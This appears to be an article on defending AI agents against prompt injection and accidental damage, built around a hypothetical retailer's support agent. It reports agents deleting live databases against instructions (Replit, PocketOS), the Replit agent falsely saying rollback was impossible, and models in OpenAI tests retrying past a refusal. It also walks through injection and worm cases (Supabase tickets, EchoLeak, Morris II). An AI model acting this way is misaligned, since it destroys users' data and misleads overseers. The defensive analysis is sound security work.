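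A vendor has to add such a control everywhere its agent's output appears. OpenAI added its first protection to ChatGPT in December 2023, but Rehberger found that the Mac and iPhone apps didn't have it. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed leaks by blocking the specific route the data took. If a company combines connectors from several vendors, there may be no single vendor that can block every route.

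Many products allow requests only to approved domains. These allow-lists fail when an attacker can use an approved domain to receive data or pass it on. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, and some, like the Teams service in EchoLeak, fetch other addresses on request. The list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing. In June 2026, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reported a new attack on Copilot called SearchLeak, which used Bing as the relay, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft had fixed one relay, but attackers could use another domain on its list in the same way.

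An approved domain can also change hands, as Salesforce's did, or belong to a reputable service where anyone can open an account. Willison describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork in January 2026. The agent could reach only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent use the attacker's API key to upload a user's files to the attacker's account. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.

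### Checking links before the agent opens them

OpenAI concluded that a check should cover the whole address, not just the domain. Its crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public web addresses. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software looks for an exact match in this index. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. An address that the model has just built around a customer's name won't match. If an address doesn't match, the software has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning.

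The warning is the weaker part of this design. OpenAI notes that people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among an agent's permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

Public addresses can also leak data through the agent's choice of which ones to open. If an attacker's site has *k* pages in the index, *n* visits can carry up to

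n × log₂(k) bits

With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, an agent could spell out a 20-character password in 20 visits. With 1,296 pages, one for each pair of characters, it would need only 10 visits. Rehberger suggests the software could refuse to open the same address twice in a session, which would make this harder but still let some data out.

A similar weakness affected Claude in 2026. Its web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the series of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This made the tool less convenient, since an agent often has to follow links to find what the user wants.

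### Restricted modes

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that removes more features in exchange for stronger limits. OpenAI introduced it for business plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off agent mode and deep research, limits images in answers, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Willison approves of the design because these limits don't depend on an AI model's judgment. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

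OpenAI's Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent prompt injection. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. It also says that data may still leak through connected apps or newly discovered techniques, and that the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Connected apps are the largest gap in Lockdown Mode for a business. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow apps they don't trust, even for reading, presumably because the app's operator receives whatever the agent puts in a query. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky, and advises against write actions unless the company can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.

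The retailer's email tool fails that last test. Even if the agent could email only the address that a ticket came from, an attacker who sent the ticket would receive the reply. The retailer would also have to restrict what the agent can read while it handles the ticket, for example by limiting customer searches to the sender's own record.

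## What an agent with write access can change or destroy

An agent with write access can corrupt the retailer's records and disrupt its systems, which a leak does not do, and it can also deal with customers in the retailer's name. If a hostile ticket leads the support agent to save a false delivery date, staff will base later decisions on it. An unjustified refund costs money immediately, and an email from the support address can promise a discount or send a customer to a fraudulent website. An agent that can delete records can erase a customer's order history. Even a small edit, such as changing the email address on a customer's account, may hand the account to someone else, because online shops usually send password resets to that address.

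### Grading write actions

A company can judge how dangerous a write action is by asking whether the company could undo the action, who would notice it, and how far its effects could spread before someone noticed. The table applies these questions to the support agent's three write tools.

| Tool | Can the retailer undo it? | Who notices? | How far does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update customer record | Yes, if the database keeps earlier values and someone knows which entry is wrong | Often nobody, until a worker or customer relies on the false entry | To every person, program and agent that reads the record |
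| Send email | No, the retailer can only send a correction | The recipient, who may be the attacker | To any address, and to anyone the recipient forwards it to |
| Issue refund | Sometimes, by recovering the money from the customer | Finance staff, when they check payments against returns | Usually no further than one payment, unless the attacker repeats it |

A false record may do more harm than a refund because nobody is looking for it, even though the record is easier to correct. The refund tool looks the most dangerous because it moves money, but a single refund has a known cost and leaves an entry in the accounts.

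An undo works only if someone notices the problem before the undo expires. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a false entry after 60, every remaining backup contains it. Restoring a whole database from an older copy would also erase legitimate changes made since that copy.

One tool can need different grades depending on its arguments. Adding a note about a kettle is minor, but changing a customer's email address is more serious. The grade also depends on how many records a call can change. The retailer's update tool changes one customer's record per call, but some agents have a general tool that accepts any command in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. A single call to such a tool can change every record that the agent's account has permission to change.

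### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its MCP server lets an agent run SQL commands on them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how the security firm General Analysis showed that an attacker could steal private data from a support system built this way.

The database used row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each user can read or change. According to Pomerium, another security company, customers could only create their own tickets and messages. Human support workers could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer also used an agent in Cursor, a code editor, that connected with a credential called service_role, which bypasses all the row-level rules by design.

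The attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions and followed them. It opened a private table of integration tokens, which are keys for connecting to other services, and copied the contents into a new message on the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

This agent didn't need an email tool, web access or an image in its answer to leak data, because it wrote the data to a part of the database that the attacker could read. A company listing the ways data could leave should therefore include every record that an outsider can see. For the retailer, that might include order notes that customers can read when they log in.

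A support worker who fell for the same ticket could not have leaked the tokens, because the worker's account couldn't open that table. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It says the rules stay in force but the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This is a fair correction about where the fault lay, but the agent could still leak the tokens because the rules didn't restrict its credential.

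Supabase also says that no customer has reported a leak through MCP. It had already tried surrounding query results with warnings to the model not to follow commands in them, and had experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to live production data. A developer building an application can follow this advice by using test data, but the retailer's support agent needs real customer records to do its job.

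Supabase's documentation recommended a read-only mode at the time and still does. Willison points out that this mode would have prevented the leak through the ticket, although a read-only agent can still leak data through links and images. The documentation also recommends a setting that limits the server to one project. Otherwise, the server can reach every project in the account.

### Trend Micro's tests on database agents

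Trend Micro, a security vendor, published three similar tests in 2026 under the name TrendAI. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park calls the pattern "return-to-tool", meaning that planted text makes an agent use its approved tools against its own organization. He argues that conventional monitoring finds nothing unusual because every call uses valid credentials.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a support agent that read tickets from a PostgreSQL database through a connector meant to be read-only. The connector enforced this limit in its own code, and a flaw let some queries bypass it. A planted ticket led the agent to read a table of access tokens and write them into the ticket's comments, much as in the Supabase case. The connector's database account must have had write permission, because otherwise the database would have rejected the comment despite the flaw.

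Datadog Security Labs published the flaw in August 2025, but Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, offered the faulty connector until early 2026. Docker removed it after a report from TrendAI. Users had downloaded it more than 100,000 times, though this doesn't show how many copies gave an agent access to live customer data.

In another of TrendAI's tests, the agent's only job was to read each new ticket and set its priority. It ran on a schedule with no person involved. A planted ticket led it to encrypt every email address in the customer table, using the database's own encryption functions and a passphrase that the attacker knew. The agent then set the ticket's priority as usual. It was under instructions not to explain database operations, so it mentioned only the routine work in its visible reply.

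A real business would notice this quickly, because customers could no longer log in or reset their passwords, but it would still have to recover the addresses. PostgreSQL keeps a log of recent changes from which staff might recover the passphrase. Managed hosting services typically keep this log for several days, while a company that runs its own busy server may lose it within minutes or hours under the default settings. If the log is gone, the company would need a backup to restore the addresses.

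TrendAI reproduced the attack with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. All six are older than the models that now do best in injection tests. The researchers went through seven versions of the ticket, revising it against the running agent, to find one that worked reliably, and they don't report a success rate. The test is good evidence of how much a successful attack can destroy, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

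TrendAI also argues that access controls miss such attacks because the agent uses only tables it has permission to use. That was true in TrendAI's test, but an agent that sets ticket priorities does not need to write to the customer table. Without that permission, the agent's account could not have encrypted the addresses, whatever the ticket contained.

Table permissions would have helped less in TrendAI's test of a passport-checking system. A customer uploads a passport image, software extracts the text, and an agent saves the details to a database and shows them to the customer for confirmation. In the test, hidden text in one image led the agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's own record and show them on the attacker's confirmation page.

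This agent did need the passport table for its job. To protect the other customers, the system would have had to limit which rows the agent could read. Park says role-based access control covers tables but not the rows within them. Row-level rules like Supabase's can fill that gap, as long as the agent's credential doesn't bypass them.

TrendAI tried 200 versions of the hidden text on each of 13 models, or 2,600 runs in total. Most of the major developers had at least one model that leaked some data at least once. TrendAI presents the runs as evidence that the weakness is widespread and doesn't use them to rank models.

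### How planted text spreads through records

When the support agent copies text from a ticket into a customer's notes, the text stays there even if staff delete the ticket. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarizes a warning from the Center for Internet Security that other applications may then use the poisoned data.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, showed that planted text can also copy itself from one assistant to the next. They called their attack Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They attacked an email assistant they had built. When it drafts a message, it searches the user's stored emails for relevant ones and adds them to the model's context.

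An attacker sends an email containing instructions, and an email assistant stores it. When the assistant later retrieves that email to write a draft, the model follows the instructions and copies them into the draft, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the new email, and the process can repeat there.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the revised results, which came from 2,000 messages belonging to 20 employees of the energy company Enron. About one in five of the generated emails compromised a new assistant. Over 20 hops from one assistant to the next, the attack worked nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

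A rough way to estimate whether such a worm would grow is

R = m × c

where m is the number of emails an affected assistant drafts before someone removes the planted message, and c is the share of those emails that compromise a new assistant. The worm grows if R is above 1. If c is one in five, an assistant has to draft more than five emails. That rate assumes recipients who use the same kind of assistant. If only a tenth of recipients did, the worm would need more than 50 emails, and people who read their drafts before sending them would slow it further.

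Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for similarities between a model's input and its output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary cases. It would probably miss a planted claim that a customer's refunds have prior approval, since such a claim can do harm without copying itself.

The researchers kept Morris II in the laboratory to avoid releasing a real worm. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) later reproduced the attack with Falcon3, an open model from December 2024. The planted message was close to some ordinary emails in the index the assistant searches, so it would be harder to detect.

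Newer experiments have gone beyond email. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a self-spreading attack in a production-scale system of agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moves between agent frameworks through stored files, without human action.

In July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a worm that spreads through Microsoft Word documents. Hidden text in a source document leads Copilot to change figures in the document it is helping to write, and to copy the hidden text into it (The Next Web, *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*). For example, a compromised market analysis from the internet could corrupt a company's financial report (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published the worm, and no fix covered the whole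 class of attack (Willison, 2026).

Måløy's worm spreads only when someone uses an affected file in Copilot, so it would probably move more slowly than an email worm. But the damage would be hard to undo, because staff would have to find every file that carries the hidden text and every later document that drew on the false figures.

### Deletions without an attacker

An attacker may aim to delete data. Help Net Security reported that a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt for the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later. In the same month, a different coding agent deleted a live database without any attack.

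Fortune (2025) reports that an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent at the time. The deleted data included information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently depended on the agent following an instruction, because no software blocked the command.

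When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback wouldn't work, but he later recovered it himself. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had continued to believe the agent's false answer, he could have lost the data permanently.

The agent's own explanation was that it had panicked and ignored its instructions. This is weak evidence of the cause, since the same model had just given a false answer about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, identified a more useful cause, which was that an agent working in development could delete production data. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode.

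In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts of the accident. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. Railway required no confirmation for the deletion, which took nine seconds.

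The agent deleted the volume even though PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules and its own instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The volume's backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest other copy was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental businesses couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the next day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

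Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

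Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. In either case, the agent could delete a production database with a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases like these, in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, and its count can't show how often agents fail because it leaves out the tasks that went well.

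### How permissions limit both kinds of loss

Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about injection, because an attacker can aim for the most harmful action available rather than causing harm by chance. Progress on one problem doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Willison describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to get an assistant to leak a secret, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which also deleted the PocketOS database without any hostile text prompting it to.

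The earlier estimate of yearly loss from hostile tickets can include accidents too:

expected loss = (N × p × L₁) + (T × q × L₂)

As before, N is the number of hostile tickets and p is the share that succeed. T is the number of ordinary tasks, and q is the share in which the agent does something harmful by mistake. L₁ and L₂ are the average losses from a successful attack and from an accident. Training against injection reduces p but may leave q unchanged. Narrower permissions reduce the largest possible loss from either cause, because the agent can change or delete only the data its credentials allow.

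Suppose the retailer can expect one successful attack and one harmful accident a year. If the agent can edit only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling, each will probably damage one record. If the agent has a general SQL tool and an account with full access, either could destroy the whole customer table. Similarly, a token that could only manage domains would have protected the PocketOS database from both a planted instruction and a mistaken guess.

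Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where the 6,000 attempts failed. The PocketOS deletion gives companies a reason not to let an agent do irreversible damage even if no outsider can write anything it reads.

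## Separating permission to read from permission to write

Narrower permissions limit the loss from attacks and accidents, but they also reduce what an agent can do. The retailer wants its support agent to read and settle strangers' tickets. Two ideas from the 1970s help show how far the agent can safely combine these jobs.

### Least privilege and integrity levels

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), stated the rule of least privilege for both programs and users. Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible. Their glossary treats permission to read and to write as different kinds of access.

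Least privilege would remove much of the support agent's access. The kettle ticket requires one refund, one note and one email, but the agent's service account can refund any order, edit any record and email any address. The agent would still have the refund tool, because its job requires refunds. It would also keep that tool after opening a hostile ticket, because least privilege doesn't account for what the agent has just read.

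Kenneth Biba's integrity model of 1977 addresses this gap. Biba was concerned with sabotage of national security data, and his model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under one version, the low-water mark policy, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level:

I(program) after reading = min(I(program), I(data))

The program may then change only data at or below its new level:

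I(target) ≤ I(program)

The retailer could assign level 2 to customer records and refunds, and level 1 to tickets, since anyone can write one. The agent starts at level 2 and drops to level 1 when it opens a ticket. It can still reply to the ticket, but it can't edit a customer record or issue a refund. The rule applies to every ticket, including harmless ones, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting an injection.

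Biba also proved that text can't gain trust by passing through intermediaries. An agent that reads a ticket and summarizes it can store the summary only at level 1. A second agent that reads the summary drops to level 1 as well. No step raises the level, so no chain of agents can carry the ticket's text into a level 2 record.

The low-water mark policy is awkward in practice, as Biba acknowledged. A program can lock itself out of data it needs, and only a restart restores its level. He described two alternatives. Strict integrity forbids a program to read less trusted data, so an agent that could issue refunds could never open a ticket. The ring policy lets a program read anything while keeping its original level, and relies on the program to check what it reads. An agent with permanent write access effectively works under the ring policy. This policy may be acceptable for an ordinary program,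 because a developer can verify its code, but nobody can similarly verify that a language model will ignore a planted instruction.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

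Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. The properties resemble the three conditions for a leak, but property C also covers changes to data.

Meta argues that the most serious attacks need a complete path from A through B to C. Its example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's private mail. If the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders, the instructions never reach it. If it runs in a test environment without private data, it has nothing valuable to forward. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the attacker doesn't receive the data.

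If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and requires a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. The developer can also divide the task between sessions, each starting with an empty context. Within one session, an agent may switch from one permitted pair of properties to another if it cannot switch back. For example, it could research a question on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

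Starting a new session serves the same purpose as the restart in Biba's model, but it fails if the agent loads saved notes that contain text written by a stranger.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of the rule, describes a diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". This label is too strong, because each pair still allows some harm. An agent with A and C could read tickets and send email without access to customer data. A hostile ticket could still make it send a fraudulent offer from the retailer's address. A company might argue that its mail account is a sensitive system, so this agent also has B. The rule's protection therefore depends partly on how broadly the company defines B.

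An agent with only A and B could read tickets and customer records but change nothing. It could still wrongly tell a worker that the espresso machine qualifies for a refund, and the worker could then issue one. The rule doesn't prevent false answers, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence result. But the refund costs the retailer the same whether the agent or a misled worker issues it.

The PocketOS deletion needed only B and C, since no hostile text was involved. Meta says the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. So the Rule of Two is useful for finding agents that clearly need more control, including the retailer's, but an agent that passes it may still need tighter permissions.

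### Credentials, database roles and scopes

Telling a model never to write doesn't remove its write access. The model can still produce the call, and the retailer's program will run it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For refunds, that means the payment system should enforce the limits itself.

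The retailer can start by using a read-only credential in the code that reads tickets and searches customers, and a different credential in the code for each write tool. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials for a single task and resource, stored outside the model's context. The retailer also has to keep other credentials away from the agent, because the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file. If something goes wrong, staff have to revoke the agent's credentials as well as stop it, because another service may still hold a working token.

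The retailer can create a database role, which is an account with its own list of permissions. A reading role can query certain tables, but the database will reject any attempt to add, change or delete rows, regardless of the SQL that the agent sends. This is more reliable than a read-only setting in a connector's code, which TrendAI's tests showed can fail when the database account still has permission to write.

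For cloud services, the usual mechanism is OAuth, a standard by which a user or administrator gives one program limited access to another. The limits are called scopes. In an example from *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software company WunderGraph, an agent needs the scope employees:read to list employees and employees:write to update one. The agent would first get permission to connect and discover tools, and request the write scope only when it tried to use a write tool. WunderGraph built this "step-up" process but found that it doesn't yet work smoothly.

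Model Context Protocol guidance also recommends starting with low-risk reading scopes and warns against broad ones such as db:\*, which covers every operation on a database. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes a program needs, the program requests every scope the server lists. When a program requests an additional scope, it also requests its earlier ones again so as not to lose them. An agent that needs write access for one ticket may therefore keep it for the next, unless the credential expires or the program gives it up. Under Biba's policy, by contrast, an agent's permissions shrink as it reads.

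Even a narrow scope usually limits the kind of action but not which records it can affect. A scope for issuing refunds would allow refunds for both the kettle and the espresso machine. The retailer also needs to check that the order belongs to the customer, that the amount is within a limit and that nobody has already refunded the order.

Permissions can also widen after a company has approved them. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a connector that was read-only, and advises companies to block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. An agent with administrative tools may also give itself broader permissions than its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated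 check blocked the attempt.

### Withdrawing write tools after an untrusted read

An agent could start with write tools and lose them when it reads untrusted content, as in the low-water mark policy. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can't withdraw the tools this way. Under the protocol's July 2026 version, the list of tools a server offers can depend on the credential a program presents, but it must not change as a side effect of earlier requests. The host program therefore has to withdraw them.

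It could do so in four steps:

1. Before the session, the retailer marks each tool whose results may contain text from outsiders.
2. When one of these tools returns a result, the program records that the session is now untrusted.
3. The program removes the write tools from the list it sends to the model and replaces the session's credential with a reading one.
4. It rejects any later call to a write tool, because the model may still produce one from memory of the earlier list.

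The third and fourth steps both matter. Hiding a tool from the model makes the model less likely to try calling it, but only the rejection and the narrower credential prevent the call from working. The program also has to keep the session marked as untrusted when it summarizes a long conversation.

This suits an agent that does most of its writing before it reads anything from outside, such as one that updates stock records from internal counts and then checks a supplier's website. The support agent opens the ticket first, so it would lose its write tools immediately and could only advise a worker. A less strict option is to keep the tools but require approval for every write once the session is untrusted.

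### Separate reading and writing agents

The retailer could instead use two agents. A reading agent would open the ticket and search the records with a read-only credential. A writing agent would have the tools for refunds and updates but would never see the ticket. An injection that took over the reading agent would not directly give the attacker a write tool.

The message from the reading agent to the writing agent is the weak point, because a free-text summary can include a false claim planted in the ticket. Under Biba's model, the summary would keep the ticket's low integrity level.

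Summaries can also contain instructions that nobody planted. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* discusses a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. A model in training was summarizing its own work history and added invented instructions telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI observed no effect on the model's later behavior and saw such cases extremely rarely. Still, a developer can't assume that a summary contains only facts from the source.

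A form with fixed fields is safer than a summary. The reading agent might pass on only an order number, one of four types of complaint and a proposed action. Ordinary software could check that the order belongs to the sender before the writing agent receives the form. There would be no room for a persuasive paragraph, although the reading agent could still enter the espresso machine's order number. (More elaborate designs also track which values came from untrusted text.)

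### Why MCP's labels don't enforce anything

An MCP server can attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reviewed the four that describe a tool's behavior:

| Label | What it describes | Value assumed if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | Yes |
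| idempotentHint | Whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

The assumed values are cautious, but many servers omit the labels and host programs differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A label doesn't change what a tool can do. Whoever runs the server writes the labels, so a dishonest developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original discussion how a program could use a label that couldn't be trusted. The compromise was to call every label a hint. Host programs must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Companies that need a guarantee should use network controls or isolation.

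A tool can be accurately labeled read-only and still be unsafe. The retailer's parcel-tracking connector may change nothing, so its developer can honestly mark it as read-only, yet every request could send a customer's details to the developer's server. The risk also depends on the other tools in a session. A tool that searches email is more dangerous when the agent can also send messages to strangers, and a label on the search tool can't show that.

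A program can use labels from a trusted server to help decide when to apply rules that the program itself enforces. It could skip approval for a read-only tool and require it for a destructive one, or block tools that contact outsiders once the agent has opened private data. The maintainers reported that no MCP host program showed the labels in its approval prompts. The closest feature in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Several proposals for new labels were still in draft.

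### Permission to propose

A company can also grant a permission between reading and writing, which lets an agent propose a change but not make it. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that may fix a bug and submit the fix for review, but may not merge it into the company's product. Planted text could still lead the agent to propose something harmful or waste its time, but a harmful change would reach customers only if it passed review.

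An approval gate on the agent's refunds applies a principle older than AI. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgment. They also recommended that some mechanisms require two keys, held by separate people or programs, so that one mistake or deception isn't enough to open them.

The second key protects the retailer only if the agent can't use it. The retailer could let the agent add proposed refunds to a queue but give it no access to the payment system. A worker would approve an entry on a separate screen that the agent can't operate. The payment program would then check the approval and refund exactly the order and amount in the stored entry. If the agent could edit the entry after approval, it could get a refund approved for the kettle and then change it to the espresso machine.

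OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential result it can produce before someone or something else has to decide. For the original support agent, this could include refunding every order in the system. If the agent can only add refunds to a queue for approval, it is a long list of proposed refunds. But requiring approval for one action doesn't limit the others. OpenAI notes that having a person check an outgoing email doesn't undo the agent's earlier access to sensitive records, which might leak another way.

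A company also has to define the agent's task, since a payment can be within every limit and still be wrong. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a new contract. Conventional software would stop because no rule covered renewals, whereas an agent may infer that renewing helps with its task.

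### Instructions to ask for confirmation

Some developers also train and instruct the model to ask before it acts. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran its models with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra caused unwanted outcomes:

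| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

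The policy reduced Sol's overall rate by more than half and Astra's by about an eighth. Astra's training already covered being careful with consequential actions, so the policy had less to correct. Switching from Sol to Astra helped more than adding the policy, since Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it.

The policy helped both models most on transactions, where it is fairly clear when to ask. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration, which rose slightly, though the rise could be chance. An agent that doesn't recognize a disclosure as risky has no reason to stop and ask about it.

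These tests measured mistakes in confusing situations and did not include planted instructions, so they don't show how well a confirmation policy would withstand an attacker. The policy is also text in the model's context, which the model can fail to follow. The 3.0% failure rate comes from deliberately difficult tasks and doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work, but it is a reason to keep a control that works even when the model doesn't ask for confirmation.

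An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. In another of OpenAI's tests, a second model had just blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar in substance. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the workplace software, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. But if the retailer blocks refunds without also restricting store credit, an agent might issue store credit instead.

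### How often people approve without checking

Approval gates depend on people to refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of the proposed commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence of carelessness. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

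People had similar trouble with security warnings long before AI agents. tianpan.co (2026) cites a 2013 study in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections.

Some users turn the prompts off. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A system that requests approval too often may therefore protect less than one that requests it only for serious actions.

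The effect on the retailer's risk is easy to estimate. If *p* is the share of hostile tickets that lead the agent to propose a harmful action, and *c* is the share of those proposals that reviewers catch, then the share that succeeds is

p × (1 − c)

With 1,000 hostile tickets and a *p* of 0.21%, the agent would make about 2.1 harmful proposals. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of them would let about 1.8 through, while reviewers who caught 90% would let about 0.2 through. The testers' rate may not apply to a support desk, because they judged commands in a test project that wasn't their own, whereas a support worker knows what a kettle refund should look like. But the retailer shouldn't assume a high value of *c* without measuring it, for instance by adding harmless fake proposals to the queue.

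Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people pay more attention to a plan, or because plans more often need changes for ordinary reasons. Either way, it makes sense for the retailer to show the worker one complete proposal per ticket. The kettle ticket requires three writes, so 10,000 similar tickets would produce 30,000 prompts if each write needed its own approval, but only 10,000 if the writes were grouped by ticket. Automatically approving harmless notes and standard replies could reduce the number much further.

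Another option is an automated approver, such as Claude Code's auto mode. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only six that the testers blocked. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

Independent tests give less reason for confidence. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. That version missed a significantly higher share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time by making the agent run a disguised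 file. In some runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

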